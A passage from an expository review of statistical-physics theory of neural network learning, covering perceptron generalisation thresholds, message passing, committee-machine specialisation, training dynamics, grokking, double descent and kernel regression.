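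Mathematicians soon proved that a transition occurs, though with higher thresholds. Baum and Lyuu showed in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that the teacher is almost certainly the only solution at α = 2.0821. *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, by Lyuu and Rivin, lowered this threshold to 1.448, the value from the simple count above. Haussler and colleagues extended the count to a rigorous bound on the whole learning curve and reported that exhaustive searches with up to 32 weights agree with the replica picture.

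The standard worst-case bound for this class does not match the shape of the true learning curve. It uses only the number of students, 2^N, and limits the error to about (log 2)/α, which declines smoothly. At α = 1.5 it guarantees an error below 46%, when the true error is zero. It implies a perfect student only once it drops below the smallest possible nonzero error, that of a student with a single wrong weight. For N = 10,000 this error is 0.64%, and the bound needs about 1.1 million examples to get below it, compared with about 14,500 for the count by distance. In general the worst-case bound requires on the order of N^1.5 examples instead of N, because it counts every student with an error above ε as if its error were exactly ε. However, it holds for any distribution of inputs, whereas the sharper count requires knowing that distribution.

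### Approximate message passing

Above α ≈ 1.245 an exhaustive search would find the teacher, but it would have to go through 2^N weight vectors. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, asked how well an efficient algorithm, generalised approximate message passing, does instead. It keeps an estimate of each weight, somewhere between −1 and 1, together with its uncertainty, and repeats four steps:

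1. Predict every example's weighted sum from the current estimates of the weights.
2. Use the example's label to work out how far the prediction should shift.
3. For each weight, add up the shifts from all examples, each multiplied by the matching input coordinate, and combine the total with the old estimate. The result behaves like the true weight plus Gaussian noise of known variance.
4. Replace the old estimate by the average value of the weight given this noisy reading. For weights of ±1 this is a hyperbolic tangent.

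The prediction in step 1 includes a correction because every example has already influenced the current estimates. Without the correction, the algorithm would count that influence as new evidence.

Since the noise in step 3 is Gaussian, a single number is enough to follow the algorithm in a large system: the overlap q between its estimates and the teacher. For the binary perceptron, each round updates q through

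q̂ = (α/π) (1−q)^(−1/2) ∫ Dt e^(−qt²/2) / Ψ(√q t), then q = ∫ Dt tanh(√q̂ t + q̂).

These equations are called state evolution. Their fixed points are the extrema of the replica formula, so the algorithm can stop at any extremum. It starts near q = 0, and q increases until it reaches its value at the first extremum.

Below the jump, this resting point is the Bayes-optimal one. Just above the jump, the right answer is the teacher at q = 1, but the extremum with q < 1 still exists and the algorithm stops there, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. At α = 1.4, for example, it stops at q ≈ 0.79 and is wrong on 15% of new inputs, even though only one teacher fits the training set. The extremum disappears at α ≈ 1.493, and from there on the algorithm recovers the teacher. Earlier physicists had also calculated this value but, as Barbier and colleagues note, gave it no algorithmic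 meaning.

Barbier and colleagues also proved that the replica formula is correct for single-layer teacher–student models, under technical conditions that allow many kinds of weights and output functions. They gradually deform the learning problem into much simpler problems of estimating single numbers from noisy observations, and track how log Z changes. The proof applies when the student knows how the data were generated, apart from the teacher's weights. They put the jump at 1.249, slightly above the 1.245 reported elsewhere, and did not bound the numerical error. If most weights are zero and the rest are Gaussian, their equations show no jump, and message passing is optimal at every α.

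### How hard the gap is

Barbier and colleagues called the interval between the two thresholds the hard phase. They knew of no efficient algorithm that beats message passing there, and conjectured that none exists for problems that are NP-complete in the worst case. The gap can be wider for other output functions. If the output depends only on whether the weighted sum is large or small in absolute value, and both labels are equally common, binary weights can in principle be recovered once α reaches 1. Message passing needs α ≈ 1.566 to recover them, and below α ≈ 1.36 it does no better than guessing.

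The conjecture fails in its general form when the outputs are free of noise. One counterexample is a teacher that outputs the absolute value of its weighted sum. Barbier and colleagues found that message passing needs at least 1.128 N examples to recover such a teacher when its N weights are Gaussian. In 2021 Min Jae Song, Ilias Zadik and Joan Bruna showed that N + 1 are enough for an efficient algorithm that searches for short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in high-dimensional space). Any N + 1 inputs in N dimensions satisfy a linear relation, and the teacher's weighted sums must satisfy the same one. The outputs give the sizes of these sums but not their signs, so the algorithm has to find a combination of signs that makes a sum of known numbers equal zero. Lattice reduction does this quickly if the numbers are accurate to enough digits. With ordinary measurement noise,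 the method fails because a huge number of wrong sign combinations also bring the sum close to zero.

"Hard" therefore means at most hard for message passing and other methods that tolerate noise. The algorithm of Song and colleagues does not close the gap between 1.25 and 1.49, because a perceptron's label gives only the sign of the weighted sum, which is an inequality rather than an equation. But it weakens the argument that a problem must be hard because message passing fails on it. On the other hand, Benedetti and colleagues cite a proof that known algorithms for the symmetric binary perceptron are close to the best possible if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

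In 2025 Benedetti and colleagues still counted the binary perceptron among the problems in which the best efficient algorithms need more examples than it takes to determine the teacher. They also distinguished finding the teacher from finding any student that fits the training set. The two tasks coincide above the jump. Below it only the second makes sense, and it may become hard even before α reaches the jump. They estimate that an overlap gap opens at α ≈ 1.15 and blocks stable algorithms, though they know the estimate is inexact. In their own model, the output alternates as the weighted sum grows. Faster alternation lowers the number of examples that determine the teacher towards N, but the number that message passing needs grows without limit. They suggest cryptographic uses for the model, since computing the labels from the weights is easy and recovering the weights from the labels appears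 to be very hard.

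## Networks with hidden units

A perceptron can only separate its inputs with a flat border. Deep networks overcome this limit with hidden units, which sit between input and output and compute features of the input. A theory of such networks has to explain what each hidden unit learns as well as how large the error is. In the early 1990s, physicists began with the simplest case, the committee machine.

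### The committee machine

A committee machine has K hidden units. Each is a perceptron with its own weight vector w_l, and the output is their majority vote:

y = sign[ Σ_l sign(w_l·x) ].

Gabrié and colleagues credit Schwarze and Hertz (1993) with extending the replica calculation to committees in which every hidden unit receives the whole input. When teacher and student are both committee machines with K units and N inputs, the order parameter is a K × K matrix,

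q_lm = w*_l·w_m / N,

where w*_l is the weight vector of teacher unit l and w_m that of student unit m.

Renumbering the hidden units of a network leaves its output unchanged, so there are K! equally good ways to match student units to teacher units. With few examples, the typical student keeps this symmetry. All entries of q are equal, and every student unit has learned the same average of the teacher's units. Above a threshold number of examples, the symmetry breaks. Each student unit then aligns with one teacher unit, and after suitable renumbering the diagonal entries of q are larger than the rest. Physicists call this change specialisation. It resembles the cooling of a magnet, which ends up magnetised in one of several directions of equal energy. Specialisation requires non-linear hidden units, because a network of linear units depends only on the sum of their weight vectors.

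For two hidden units with Gaussian weights, Aubin and colleagues found in *The committee machine* that specialisation sets in continuously at α ≈ 2.04, or about one example per weight. With binary weights, the examples determine the teacher from α ≈ 1.54. Message passing starts to specialise only at 1.58 and reaches zero error at 1.99, so there is a hard phase, as in the binary perceptron.

The hard phase is much larger when K is large (but still far smaller than N). A specialised solution first appears at about 7.17 examples per weight and becomes dominant at 7.65, where the error drops suddenly. Before the drop, a student picked at random from those that fit the training set is wrong on 28% of new inputs.

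The 28% error arises because, before specialisation, the student has learned only the sum of the teacher's weight vectors. A Gaussian variable and its sign have correlation √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so the teacher's vote total, Σ sign(w*_l·x), has this correlation with the plain sum Σ w*_l·x. The student's vote total has the same correlation with that sum and is otherwise unrelated to the teacher's, so the two totals have correlation 2/π ≈ 0.64. For large K both totals are Gaussian, and the perceptron formula with cos θ = 2/π gives θ ≈ 50.5° and an error of 50.5/180, or 28%.

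After the drop, the error approaches 1.25 divided by the number of examples per weight, which is twice the error of a randomly picked perceptron student with the same number of examples per weight. But message passing stays on the plateau at any fixed number of examples per weight. Aubin and colleagues concluded that it needs on the order of K²N examples, a factor of order K more than the KN that are enough in principle. They also proved the replica formula for a fixed number of hidden units, under one technical assumption that they could not prove.

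Specialisation in large networks can be sudden or gradual, depending on the activation function, which a hidden unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. In a soft committee machine, this function is usually smooth, and the network's output is the sum of the hidden units' outputs instead of a vote. For S-shaped (sigmoidal) activations, *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* reports a continuous transition with two hidden units and a first-order one with three or more. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2026) reports a continuous transition for the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) also describes a continuous transition, beyond which the learning curves for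 ten and for a million hidden units coincide.

### Training on a stream of examples

The replica calculation does not show whether or how training reaches a specialised state. In 1995, David Saad and Sara Solla derived equations that describe training for online learning, where every step uses a new example. Goldt, Advani and colleagues later justified these equations rigorously in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019).

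The student is a soft committee machine with K units and the teacher one with M units. For an input x, write λ_i = w_i·x/√N for the student's weighted sums, ρ_n = w*_n·x/√N for the teacher's, and g for the activation. The student's shortfall on the example is δ = Σ_n g(ρ_n) − Σ_i g(λ_i). One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate η, changes the weights by

w_i → w_i + (η/√N) δ g′(λ_i) x.

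Saad and Solla followed the overlaps R_in = w_i·w*_n/N between student and teacher units, and Q_ik = w_i·w_k/N between pairs of student units. Taking the product of the update with w*_n/N shows that a single example changes R_in by (η/N) δ g′(λ_i) ρ_n. Each such change is tiny, but N of them add up to a change of order 1, and their random parts average out. The ratio α of examples to input dimension therefore serves as a clock:

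dR_in/dα = η ⟨δ g′(λ_i) ρ_n⟩,

dQ_ik/dα = η ⟨δ g′(λ_i) λ_k⟩ + η ⟨δ g′(λ_k) λ_i⟩ + η² ⟨δ² g′(λ_i) g′(λ_k)⟩.

The angle brackets denote averages over a new input. For Gaussian inputs, all the λ and ρ are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps, including the fixed overlaps between teacher units. Every average on the right is therefore a function of the overlaps, so the equations form a closed system. With four student and four teacher units, 26 changing numbers describe training, whatever the input dimension.

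Goldt and colleagues proved that over any fixed range of α, the true overlaps differ from the solution by at most a constant divided by √N. A single training run with 784 inputs already lay close to the predicted curve. Their proof requires a bounded, smooth activation, so it does not cover ReLU.

In a typical run, the error falls quickly, stays almost constant for a long time, and then falls sharply. On the plateau, every student unit has about the same overlap with every teacher unit. Suppose the student and teacher have two units each, and let D be the difference between a student unit's overlaps with the two teacher units. If D is exactly zero for both student units, exchanging the teacher's units changes nothing, so the gradient changes both overlaps equally and D remains zero. The equations therefore have a fixed point at which no unit has specialised.

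This fixed point is unstable. A small difference D grows at a rate proportional to itself, dD/dα = cD with c > 0, and the plateau ends when D reaches order 1. Random initial weights make D of order 1/√N at the start, so it has to grow about 28-fold for 784 inputs (roughly five doublings) and 1,000-fold for a million inputs (roughly ten). The length of the plateau therefore grows only logarithmically with N. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, trace this account to Saad and Solla and cite later analyses of the logarithmic dependence.

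### Students larger than the teacher

Goldt and colleagues used the equations to study students with more hidden units than the teacher. Such a student is overparameterised relative to the rule it has to learn, and L = K − M units are superfluous. If the labels contain no noise, its error still goes to zero. If they contain noise of variance σ², and only the first layer is trainable, the final error for sigmoidal units and a small learning rate is

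ε = (ησ²/2π)(L + M/√3),

where ε is half the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's outputs. Each superfluous unit adds more error than a unit that has found its partner in the teacher, because it has nothing to learn and only picks up noise. For a teacher with two units, a student with five ends up with 3.6 times the error of a student with two.

Penalising large weights did not help the larger students in any of the experiments. The error depended on student size in the same way when the inputs were MNIST images of handwritten digits, still labelled by the teacher, as when they were Gaussian. When training reused a small set of examples, however, students larger than the teacher reached the lowest error.

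Training the second layer as well reverses the result for sigmoidal units, so the error falls as the number of student units, K, grows. Several student units align with the same teacher unit, and their output weights add up to that unit's output weight. The student therefore averages several noisy estimates of each teacher unit. With a single teacher unit, the error is proportional to 1/K. For ReLU and linear units, the error stays constant as K grows.

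These experiments all used stochastic gradient descent, but extra units raised the error in some, lowered it in others and had no effect in the rest. How well large networks generalise must therefore depend on the choice of activation and of trainable layers as well as on the algorithm. Some theorists had suggested that stochastic gradient descent by itself steers such networks towards solutions that generalise well.

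### Width in proportion to the input

In the models so far, the number of hidden units is fixed or grows much more slowly than the input dimension. Practical networks are usually much wider. Networks whose width far exceeds the number of examples are also solvable, but with the usual scaling of the weights this limit leads to lazy training, where the hidden units barely change. In the intermediate case, the width k grows in proportion to the input dimension d. The number of overlaps then grows as k², so the overlap matrix no longer simplifies the problem.

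In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) solved this case for networks with one or more hidden layers when the number of examples n is comparable to the number of weights. Because both grow as d², α now means n/d². The teacher is a network with random weights, and its labels contain Gaussian noise. The student has the same architecture and knows the noise level and the distribution of the teacher's weights. It is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it averages over all possible settings of the weights in proportion to their probability given the data.

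For Gaussian inputs, an activation function splits into uncorrelated linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, called its Hermite components. In a network with one hidden layer and output weights v_i, the linear part of the output depends on the weights only through the vector Σ v_i w_i, which has d entries. The quadratic part depends on a d × d matrix built from products of two weights, and the cubic part on an array of d³ numbers. About d² examples are enough to learn the vector completely and the matrix in part, but far too few to learn the array entry by entry. The network can get the cubic and higher parts right only by specialising, which means finding the individual w_i, from which the whole array follows.

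Below a threshold α_sp, the student learns only the best quadratic approximation to the teacher. Barbier and colleagues call this phase universal because the error does not depend on whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or ±1. Tanh has no quadratic part, so the error of a tanh network stays flat throughout this phase. Above α_sp, the student's hidden units begin to align with individual teacher units.

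The replica calculation is harder here because fixing the overlap of the quadratic parts means counting matrices instead of vectors. Barbier and colleagues replaced the true distribution of these matrices with a simpler one that has the same second moment, for which the count reduces to a known integral over rotations. They also assumed that the outputs of several sampled students on a new input are jointly Gaussian, and confirmed this numerically.

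For one hidden layer, the result is conjectured to be exact when the activation has no quadratic part. For a purely quadratic activation, a rigorous result rules out specialisation, yet the equations seem to predict it when the hidden layer is narrower than the input. The two free energies differ by at most about 1%, so numerical error may explain the discrepancy.

### Which units specialise first

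A hidden unit with a large output weight affects the labels more, so the student needs fewer examples to learn it. If all the output weights are equal, the units specialise together in a single transition. If the weights take two different sizes, there are two transitions, and the units with the larger weights specialise first. Gaussian output weights lead to an unending sequence of transitions.

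With two hidden layers, tanh activation and Gaussian output weights, the first layer specialises before the second. In the theory, the second layer's overlap with the teacher can become positive only once the first layer's has. Within the second layer, the student first learns the weights between the most influential units on both sides, then learns the others as α grows. When the output weights are equal, the second layer specialises abruptly. For three or more layers, Barbier and colleagues solved the model only for activations without linear and quadratic parts. In that case all layers specialise at the same threshold, but the student recovers the earlier layers more accurately, and deeper teachers require more examples per layer.

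In simulations with 200 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, the error closely matched the prediction, but the students started near the teacher's weights, which a real learner would not know. From random weights, the same sampling method quickly reached the error of the universal phase and then stopped improving. When the output weights took only a few values, the time to escape this plateau grew exponentially with d. For Gaussian output weights, the tests were inconclusive about whether specialisation is hard to reach. Training may therefore end with an error well above the Bayes-optimal error.

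The training algorithm Adam also stopped at a plateau. In ReLU networks with equal output weights, its error at the plateau was twice that of the universal phase, the same as for a single student sampled from that phase. Averaging s such students reduces the factor from 2 to (s+1)/s, which approaches 1 as s grows. When Adam trained a network five times as wide as the teacher, the factor was close to 1.2, the value for s = 5. The extra width thus acted like averaging over several students, much as in the narrow networks of Goldt and colleagues, but it did not lead to specialisation.

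Bayes-optimal learning assumes knowledge of the architecture and weight distribution of the process that generated the labels, which no practitioner has. A random teacher also lacks the structure of a real task. The theory does extend to some structured inputs. It predicted the error on shrunken MNIST images well except at small α, although a random teacher still supplied the labels. The theory also describes only the outcome of training, not how the network reaches it.

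### How long specialisation takes

Zhou and colleagues extended Saad and Solla's approach to wide networks trained on a stream of examples. They studied networks with a single hidden layer and output weights fixed at 1, and followed the distribution of the overlaps instead of each overlap separately. Early in training this distribution is Gaussian, and a few equations describe its evolution. The student learns the linear part of the teacher after about d/η examples and the quadratic part after about d²/η. By then it has matched the teacher's weights only up to a rotation that mixes the hidden units, and the error reaches a plateau.

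The first Hermite component beyond the quadratic one ends the plateau. Its degree r is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU, and the overlap ω between a student unit and a teacher unit grows at a rate proportional to ω^(r−1). In a narrow network, the growth rate was proportional to the asymmetry, so the plateau lengthened only logarithmically. Here a small overlap grows much more slowly. The largest overlap starts at about √(log k/k) and takes a time proportional to k^(1+r/2), up to logarithms, to reach order 1. Doubling both width and input dimension makes this time about six times as long for tanh and eight times as long for ReLU.

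This estimate ignores the noise from training on one example at a time. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, because of this noise, the learning rate must eventually shrink as the network grows, and specialisation then takes on the order of k^r examples, again up to logarithms. But in simulations with up to 560 inputs and as many hidden units, the learning rate could stay fixed and the noise-free estimate held. They attribute this to the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher, which the student has already learned. Corrections to these parts keep undoing random changes in the weights, so less noise accumulates.

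The exponential waiting times reported by Barbier and colleagues apply to a fixed training set of order d² examples. This set contains enough information to identify the teacher's units, but training does not find them in reasonable time. Training on a stream of fresh examples leads to specialisation in polynomial time but uses far more examples, on the order of d³ for a ReLU network even by the noise-free estimate. Zhou and colleagues warn that their time scales depend on using fresh examples, since others have shown that reusing examples can speed up the learning of some features.

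During the specialisation transition, a ReLU student unit may align with the exact opposite of a teacher unit. This is possible because the ReLU function equals z/2 + |z|/2, so reversing a unit's weights changes only its linear part. ReLU students get stuck in such states when all output weights are fixed at 1. Networks with tanh units avoid the problem because their higher components are all odd.

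### Overfitting and grokking

A network trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, rather than on new ones at each step, can fit the noise in the labels as well as learn the rule. Andrea Montanari and Pierfrancesco Urbani, in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025), found that under gradient descent, learning and overfitting happen on separate time scales in this case. They first let the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion, then made the network wide. Their teacher has at most a few hidden units, so the result does not cover the wide teachers above.

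In grokking, a network fits its training set early, fails on new examples for a long time, and then rather suddenly begins to generalise. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) connected this behaviour to a phase transition in what the hidden units represent. Earlier calculations had mostly dealt with a single trainable layer.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their theory as a competition between two minima, one where the network has memorised the training set and one where it has learned the rule. With more training or regularisation, the rule-based minimum becomes the more stable one, but the network can stay in the memorising minimum for some time afterwards, much as message passing stays at the wrong extremum in the binary perceptron. Their simulations showed hysteresis,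 meaning that the network's state depended on its history, which is typical of first-order transitions.

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) reports that one group disputes this explanation and attributes grokking to slow relaxation like that of a glass, without any phase transition. Both accounts are compatible with a long delay followed by a sudden improvement. Strictly, a phase transition exists only in an infinite system, and in a finite network it appears as a steep but smooth change. The paper therefore proposes repeating the experiment at several sizes to test whether the change could be a smooth crossover, and only then asking whether the transition is first-order.

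## Regression with more parameters than data

In practice, large networks predict well even though they often have more weights than training examples and can fit every training label exactly, including the noise. According to classical statistics, error on new examples should first fall as a model gains parameters, because the model can represent the rule better, and then rise, because it starts to fit noise. Much of the explanation for this discrepancy already appears in linear regression, where the error has an exact formula.

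### Least squares on both sides of the threshold

The simplest model solved in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) has n training inputs, each with p independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. The output y for an input x is β·x plus noise of variance σ², where the unknown vector β has squared length r². Least squares estimates β by minimising the squared error on the training set. When p exceeds n, infinitely many estimates fit every output exactly, and the model uses the shortest, called the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent started from zero reaches the same solution.

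The risk is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and β·x on a new input, so it leaves out the noise in the new output itself. Let γ = p/n, the inverse of the sample ratio α. For large n and p, the risk is

σ²γ/(1−γ) for γ < 1,

r²(1−1/γ) + σ²/(γ−1) for γ > 1.

The term with r² is the bias, the error that would remain without noise. The minimum-norm solution is a combination of the training inputs, which span only n of the p directions. These directions contain a fraction n/p = 1/γ of the squared length of β, and the estimate misses the rest. The terms with σ² are the variance, which comes from fitting the noise. For r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25 the formula gives:

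| γ | Bias | Variance | Risk | Risk with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Near γ = 1, least squares has a higher risk than a model that always predicts zero, whose risk is 1.

The peak arises because a finite sample of inputs varies more in some directions than in others. If the training inputs have variance v along some direction, the noise changes the estimate along it by an amount with variance σ²/(nv). The smallest v is about (1−√γ)², which is 0.086 at γ = 0.5 and 0.003 at γ = 0.9. It reaches zero at γ = 1, where there are as many equations as unknowns and fitting the noise requires very large weights. Beyond γ = 1, many different weights fit the data exactly, and the smallest nonzero v grows again, reaching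 1 at γ = 4.

At γ = 4 the model fits noise of variance 0.25 exactly on the training set, but this adds only 0.08 to the risk. The part of the estimate that fits the noise is a short vector that lines up slightly with every training input, but only by chance with a new one. Fitting noisy data exactly therefore adds little to the risk when there are many more parameters than examples. The high risk at γ = 4 comes almost entirely from the bias.

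Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the squared length of the estimate, to the average squared error. The penalty suppresses the directions with very small v, which cause the peak. Hastie and colleagues showed that the best penalty in this model is λ = σ²γ/r², and that cross-validation, which tests the model on examples left out of training, finds it. With this penalty the peak disappears and the risk rises steadily with γ, as the last column of the table shows.

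### The peak before 2019

Physicists knew about the peak around 1990. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 1989 experiment in which Vallet and colleagues used minimum-norm regression to classify artificial data. In 1990 Manfred Opper and colleagues derived the effect theoretically, showing that in certain settings the classifier improves as soon as α moves away from 1 in either direction. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) lists a 1992 paper by Krogh and Hertz among the curve's early appearances. In 2000 Robert Duin plotted error against the number of features on real data and obtained curves much like modern double descent curves.

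The name "double descent" comes from Mikhail Belkin and colleagues' paper *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018; journal version 2019). The paper describes a single curve that follows the classical U shape up to the point of exact fit and then descends again. Loog and colleagues object that the curve "has not been overlooked historically", but agree that the 2019 paper went well beyond minimum-norm regression by showing the same shape in two-layer networks and random forests.

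### When the second descent wins

With isotropic inputs, which vary equally in all directions, the second descent never reaches a lower risk than the first. In the example above, the second descent reaches its minimum of 0.75 at γ = 2, and the risk then rises back towards 1. Before the peak, the risk approaches zero as γ does. This comparison somewhat disadvantages large models, because each extra parameter adds an input coordinate with an equal share of the signal, so a larger γ also means a harder task.

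To separate the two, the number of parameters has to grow while the task stays the same. A random-features model does this. It is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights θ_i, so that training adjusts only the output weights a_i:

f(x) = Σ a_i σ(θ_i·x/√d), with i running from 1 to N.

Here σ is the activation function and d is the input dimension. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2019) derived the exact risk of this model under ridge regression when N, n and d grow in proportion. They proved the result using random matrix theory rather than the replica method.

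For a linear target with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, ReLU features, three examples per input dimension and no penalty, their formula gives a risk of 0.87 at N/n = 0.5, 3.88 at 0.9, 4.06 at 1.1, 0.50 at 2 and 0.24 at 4. As N/n grows without limit, the risk approaches 0.11. The second descent therefore reaches a much lower risk than the minimum before the peak, which is about 0.80.

It wins because the bias now falls too. Apart from a constant, each feature behaves like

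μ₁ θ_i·x/√d + μ⋆ z_i,

where z_i is independent Gaussian noise. The number μ₁ measures the linear part of the activation function and μ⋆ everything else; for ReLU they are 0.50 and 0.30. A feature is thus a noisy measurement of the input, and more features average out the measurement noise. Hastie and colleagues found the same benefit in a linear model whose many input coordinates are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. The replacement of the features by Gaussian variables is an example of universality, which means that the error depends on the data only through a few statistics.

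Two other results of Mei and Montanari differ from the isotropic case. The peak appears even when the outputs contain no noise, because both the bias and the variance diverge at N = n. With the best penalty, the risk falls steadily as N grows, whereas in the table above it rises with γ.

The model is seriously limited because it learns only the linear part of the target as long as N and n are proportional to d. Any non-linear part acts as additional noise. The wide networks of Barbier and colleagues have a similar limitation, since they need on the order of d² examples to learn even the quadratic part of their teacher.

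The position of the peak depends on the loss. Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, used the replica method to calculate the error for any convex loss. For the square loss, the peak is at N = n. For logistic regression with a tiny penalty, it is at the smallest N for which a perceptron acting on the features can classify every training example correctly. When d is much larger than n, the labels look random and this happens at N = n/2, which is Cover's capacity of two examples per weight. With more examples per dimension, the labels are easier to separate, so fewer features are needed. Loog and colleagues report that early work found no peak for the perceptron with the largest margin, probably because a perceptron can always separate noise-free labels from a teacher perceptron, so there is no threshold.

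### Kernels and built-in regularisation

With infinitely many random features, the model becomes kernel regression. A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the model predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs,

f(x) = Σ c_j K(x, x_j), with j running from 1 to n.

For random features, K(x, x′) is the average of σ(θ·x/√d) σ(θ·x′/√d) over the random weights θ.

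In high dimension, two different random inputs are nearly perpendicular, and their kernel value is close to a constant plus μ₁² x·x′/d, as in linear regression. The kernel value of an input with itself exceeds this linear formula by μ⋆². The kernel matrix of the training inputs is therefore close to that of linear regression with an extra μ⋆² on the diagonal. A ridge penalty also adds a constant to the diagonal, so on new inputs a kernel model without a penalty predicts like linear regression with a penalty of μ⋆²/μ₁². At each training input, a narrow spike makes up the difference between this smooth prediction and the label.

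Mei and Montanari call this effect self-induced regularisation. In these units the ideal penalty is the noise-to-signal ratio σ²/r², which is the rule for isotropic inputs rewritten for summed errors and rescaled inputs. In the example above, the ideal penalty is 0.25 and ReLU features supply 0.36. The resulting risk is 0.108, close to the 0.106 that linear regression achieves with the ideal penalty. If the signal-to-noise ratio is above 2.75, ReLU features supply more than the ideal penalty and any additional penalty increases the risk, so the best model in this family is one that fits its noisy training data exactly.

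### The neural tangent kernel and lazy training

A network with all layers trainable can also reduce to a model with fixed features. Let f(x; θ) be its output for weights θ, and θ₀ the initial weights. If training changes the weights only by a small vector δ, then

f(x; θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + δ·∇f(x; θ₀),

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. However non-linear the network is in x, this expression is linear in δ. Training is then linear regression with one feature per weight, namely the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. The corresponding kernel, ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), is the neural tangent kernel, and training in this regime is called lazy.

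Lazy training occurs in very wide networks when the scale of the weights is suitable. If the initial output is close to zero, gradient descent then leads to the minimum-norm solution. The formulas of Hastie and colleagues apply to such a network only if universality holds, so that Gaussian variables can replace the derivatives. They proved universality for one simple non-linear model and do not expect it to hold for every network and data source. Lazy training leaves out effects such as specialisation, and Hastie and colleagues caution that a network which learns its own features may behave differently.

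### Learning a rule and memorising exceptions

So far, fitting noise has been at best harmless, but sometimes a network needs to remember labels that follow no rule. A language model should learn that English verbs form the past tense with "-ed" and also remember that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) combines both tasks in one solvable model. The inputs are Gaussian, with α examples per input dimension. A teacher perceptron labels a fraction 1 − ε of the examples. The remaining labels, the "facts", are random, with both values equally likely. The training data do not mark which labels are facts. The model reduces to the teacher–student perceptron at ε = 0 and to Gardner's storage problem at ε = 1.

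During training, the facts are ordinary label noise. But the evaluation also measures a memorisation error, the fraction of facts that the trained model gets wrong, in addition to the generalisation error against the teacher's labels.

A perceptron cannot do well on both the teacher's rule and the facts. A perfect copy of the teacher gets half of the facts wrong, so a perceptron that fits them must have weights that point in a different direction from the teacher's. With 10% facts, a perceptron can store at most about 3.8 examples per weight, according to the formula of Farné and colleagues, compared with 2 for purely random labels.

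Any non-linear kernel model without a penalty recalls every fact, whatever α is, because the spikes at the training inputs can store arbitrary labels. The smooth part of the prediction is then free to follow the teacher. How well it does so depends on the built-in penalty μ⋆²/μ₁². For the square loss, the ideal penalty is

π/(2(1−ε)²) − 1.

This is again a noise-to-signal ratio. The best linear prediction of the labels explains a fraction 2(1−ε)²/π of their variance, and the rest acts as noise.

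If the kernel supplies exactly this amount, the model recalls every fact and also reaches the lowest generalisation error possible for these kernels with the square loss. If it supplies less, reaching the lowest error requires an explicit penalty, which shrinks the spikes, so the model forgets some facts. If it supplies more, the model recalls everything but learns the rule less well. For ε = 0.1 the ideal value is 0.94. ReLU features supply only 0.36, so they cannot combine perfect recall with their lowest error. With about 2.2 examples per dimension, the ideal kernel is wrong on 20.8% of new inputs, compared with a Bayes-optimal error of 20.1%, so perfect recall adds very little error here. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, can give a slightly lower generalisation error, but no kernel achieves both the minimum error for that loss and perfect recall.

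This result requires spare capacity. A random-features model with too few features cannot store all the facts. As the number of features grows, both of its errors approach those of the kernel model.

With many examples, the error of kernels with the square loss falls as 1/√α for every kernel and penalty, much more slowly than the Bayes-optimal error, which falls as 1/α. For ε = 0.1 and α = 100, the two errors are about 3.1% and 0.7%. Farné and colleagues conjecture from numerical results that the hinge loss gives the same slow rate. They know of no network that reaches the 1/α rate and also recalls the facts, but they suggest that one with a trainable first layer might.

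Experiments suggest that trained features can let a network classify new images well and still memorise randomly labelled examples. Farné and colleagues took correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs and added 1,228 photographs of cars with random labels, which made up a fifth of the training set. They trained convolutional networks, a standard type for images, then froze the features and refitted only the output layer with different penalties. With random features, the output layer that best told cats from dogs failed to reproduce many of the car labels. With the features that a four-layer network had learned, the best output layer reproduced all of them. The theory does not cover how training produces such features, and the experiment does not establish that the network's depth explains the result.

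## Predicting learning curves on real data

Most of the models so far have Gaussian inputs and labels from an artificial teacher. Real photographs and sentences are very different. A stronger test of the theory is to measure a few statistics of a real dataset, calculate the learning curve (the error as a function of the number of training examples) and compare it with the errors of models trained on that dataset. For kernel regression on images, the calculated and measured curves agree closely. However, kernels need far more data than the networks people use in practice, so a theory that is accurate for kernels does not yet describe those networks.

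### One equation for kernel regression

For a given source of inputs, a kernel splits into modes:

K(x, x′) = Σ λ_i φ_i(x) φ_i(x′).

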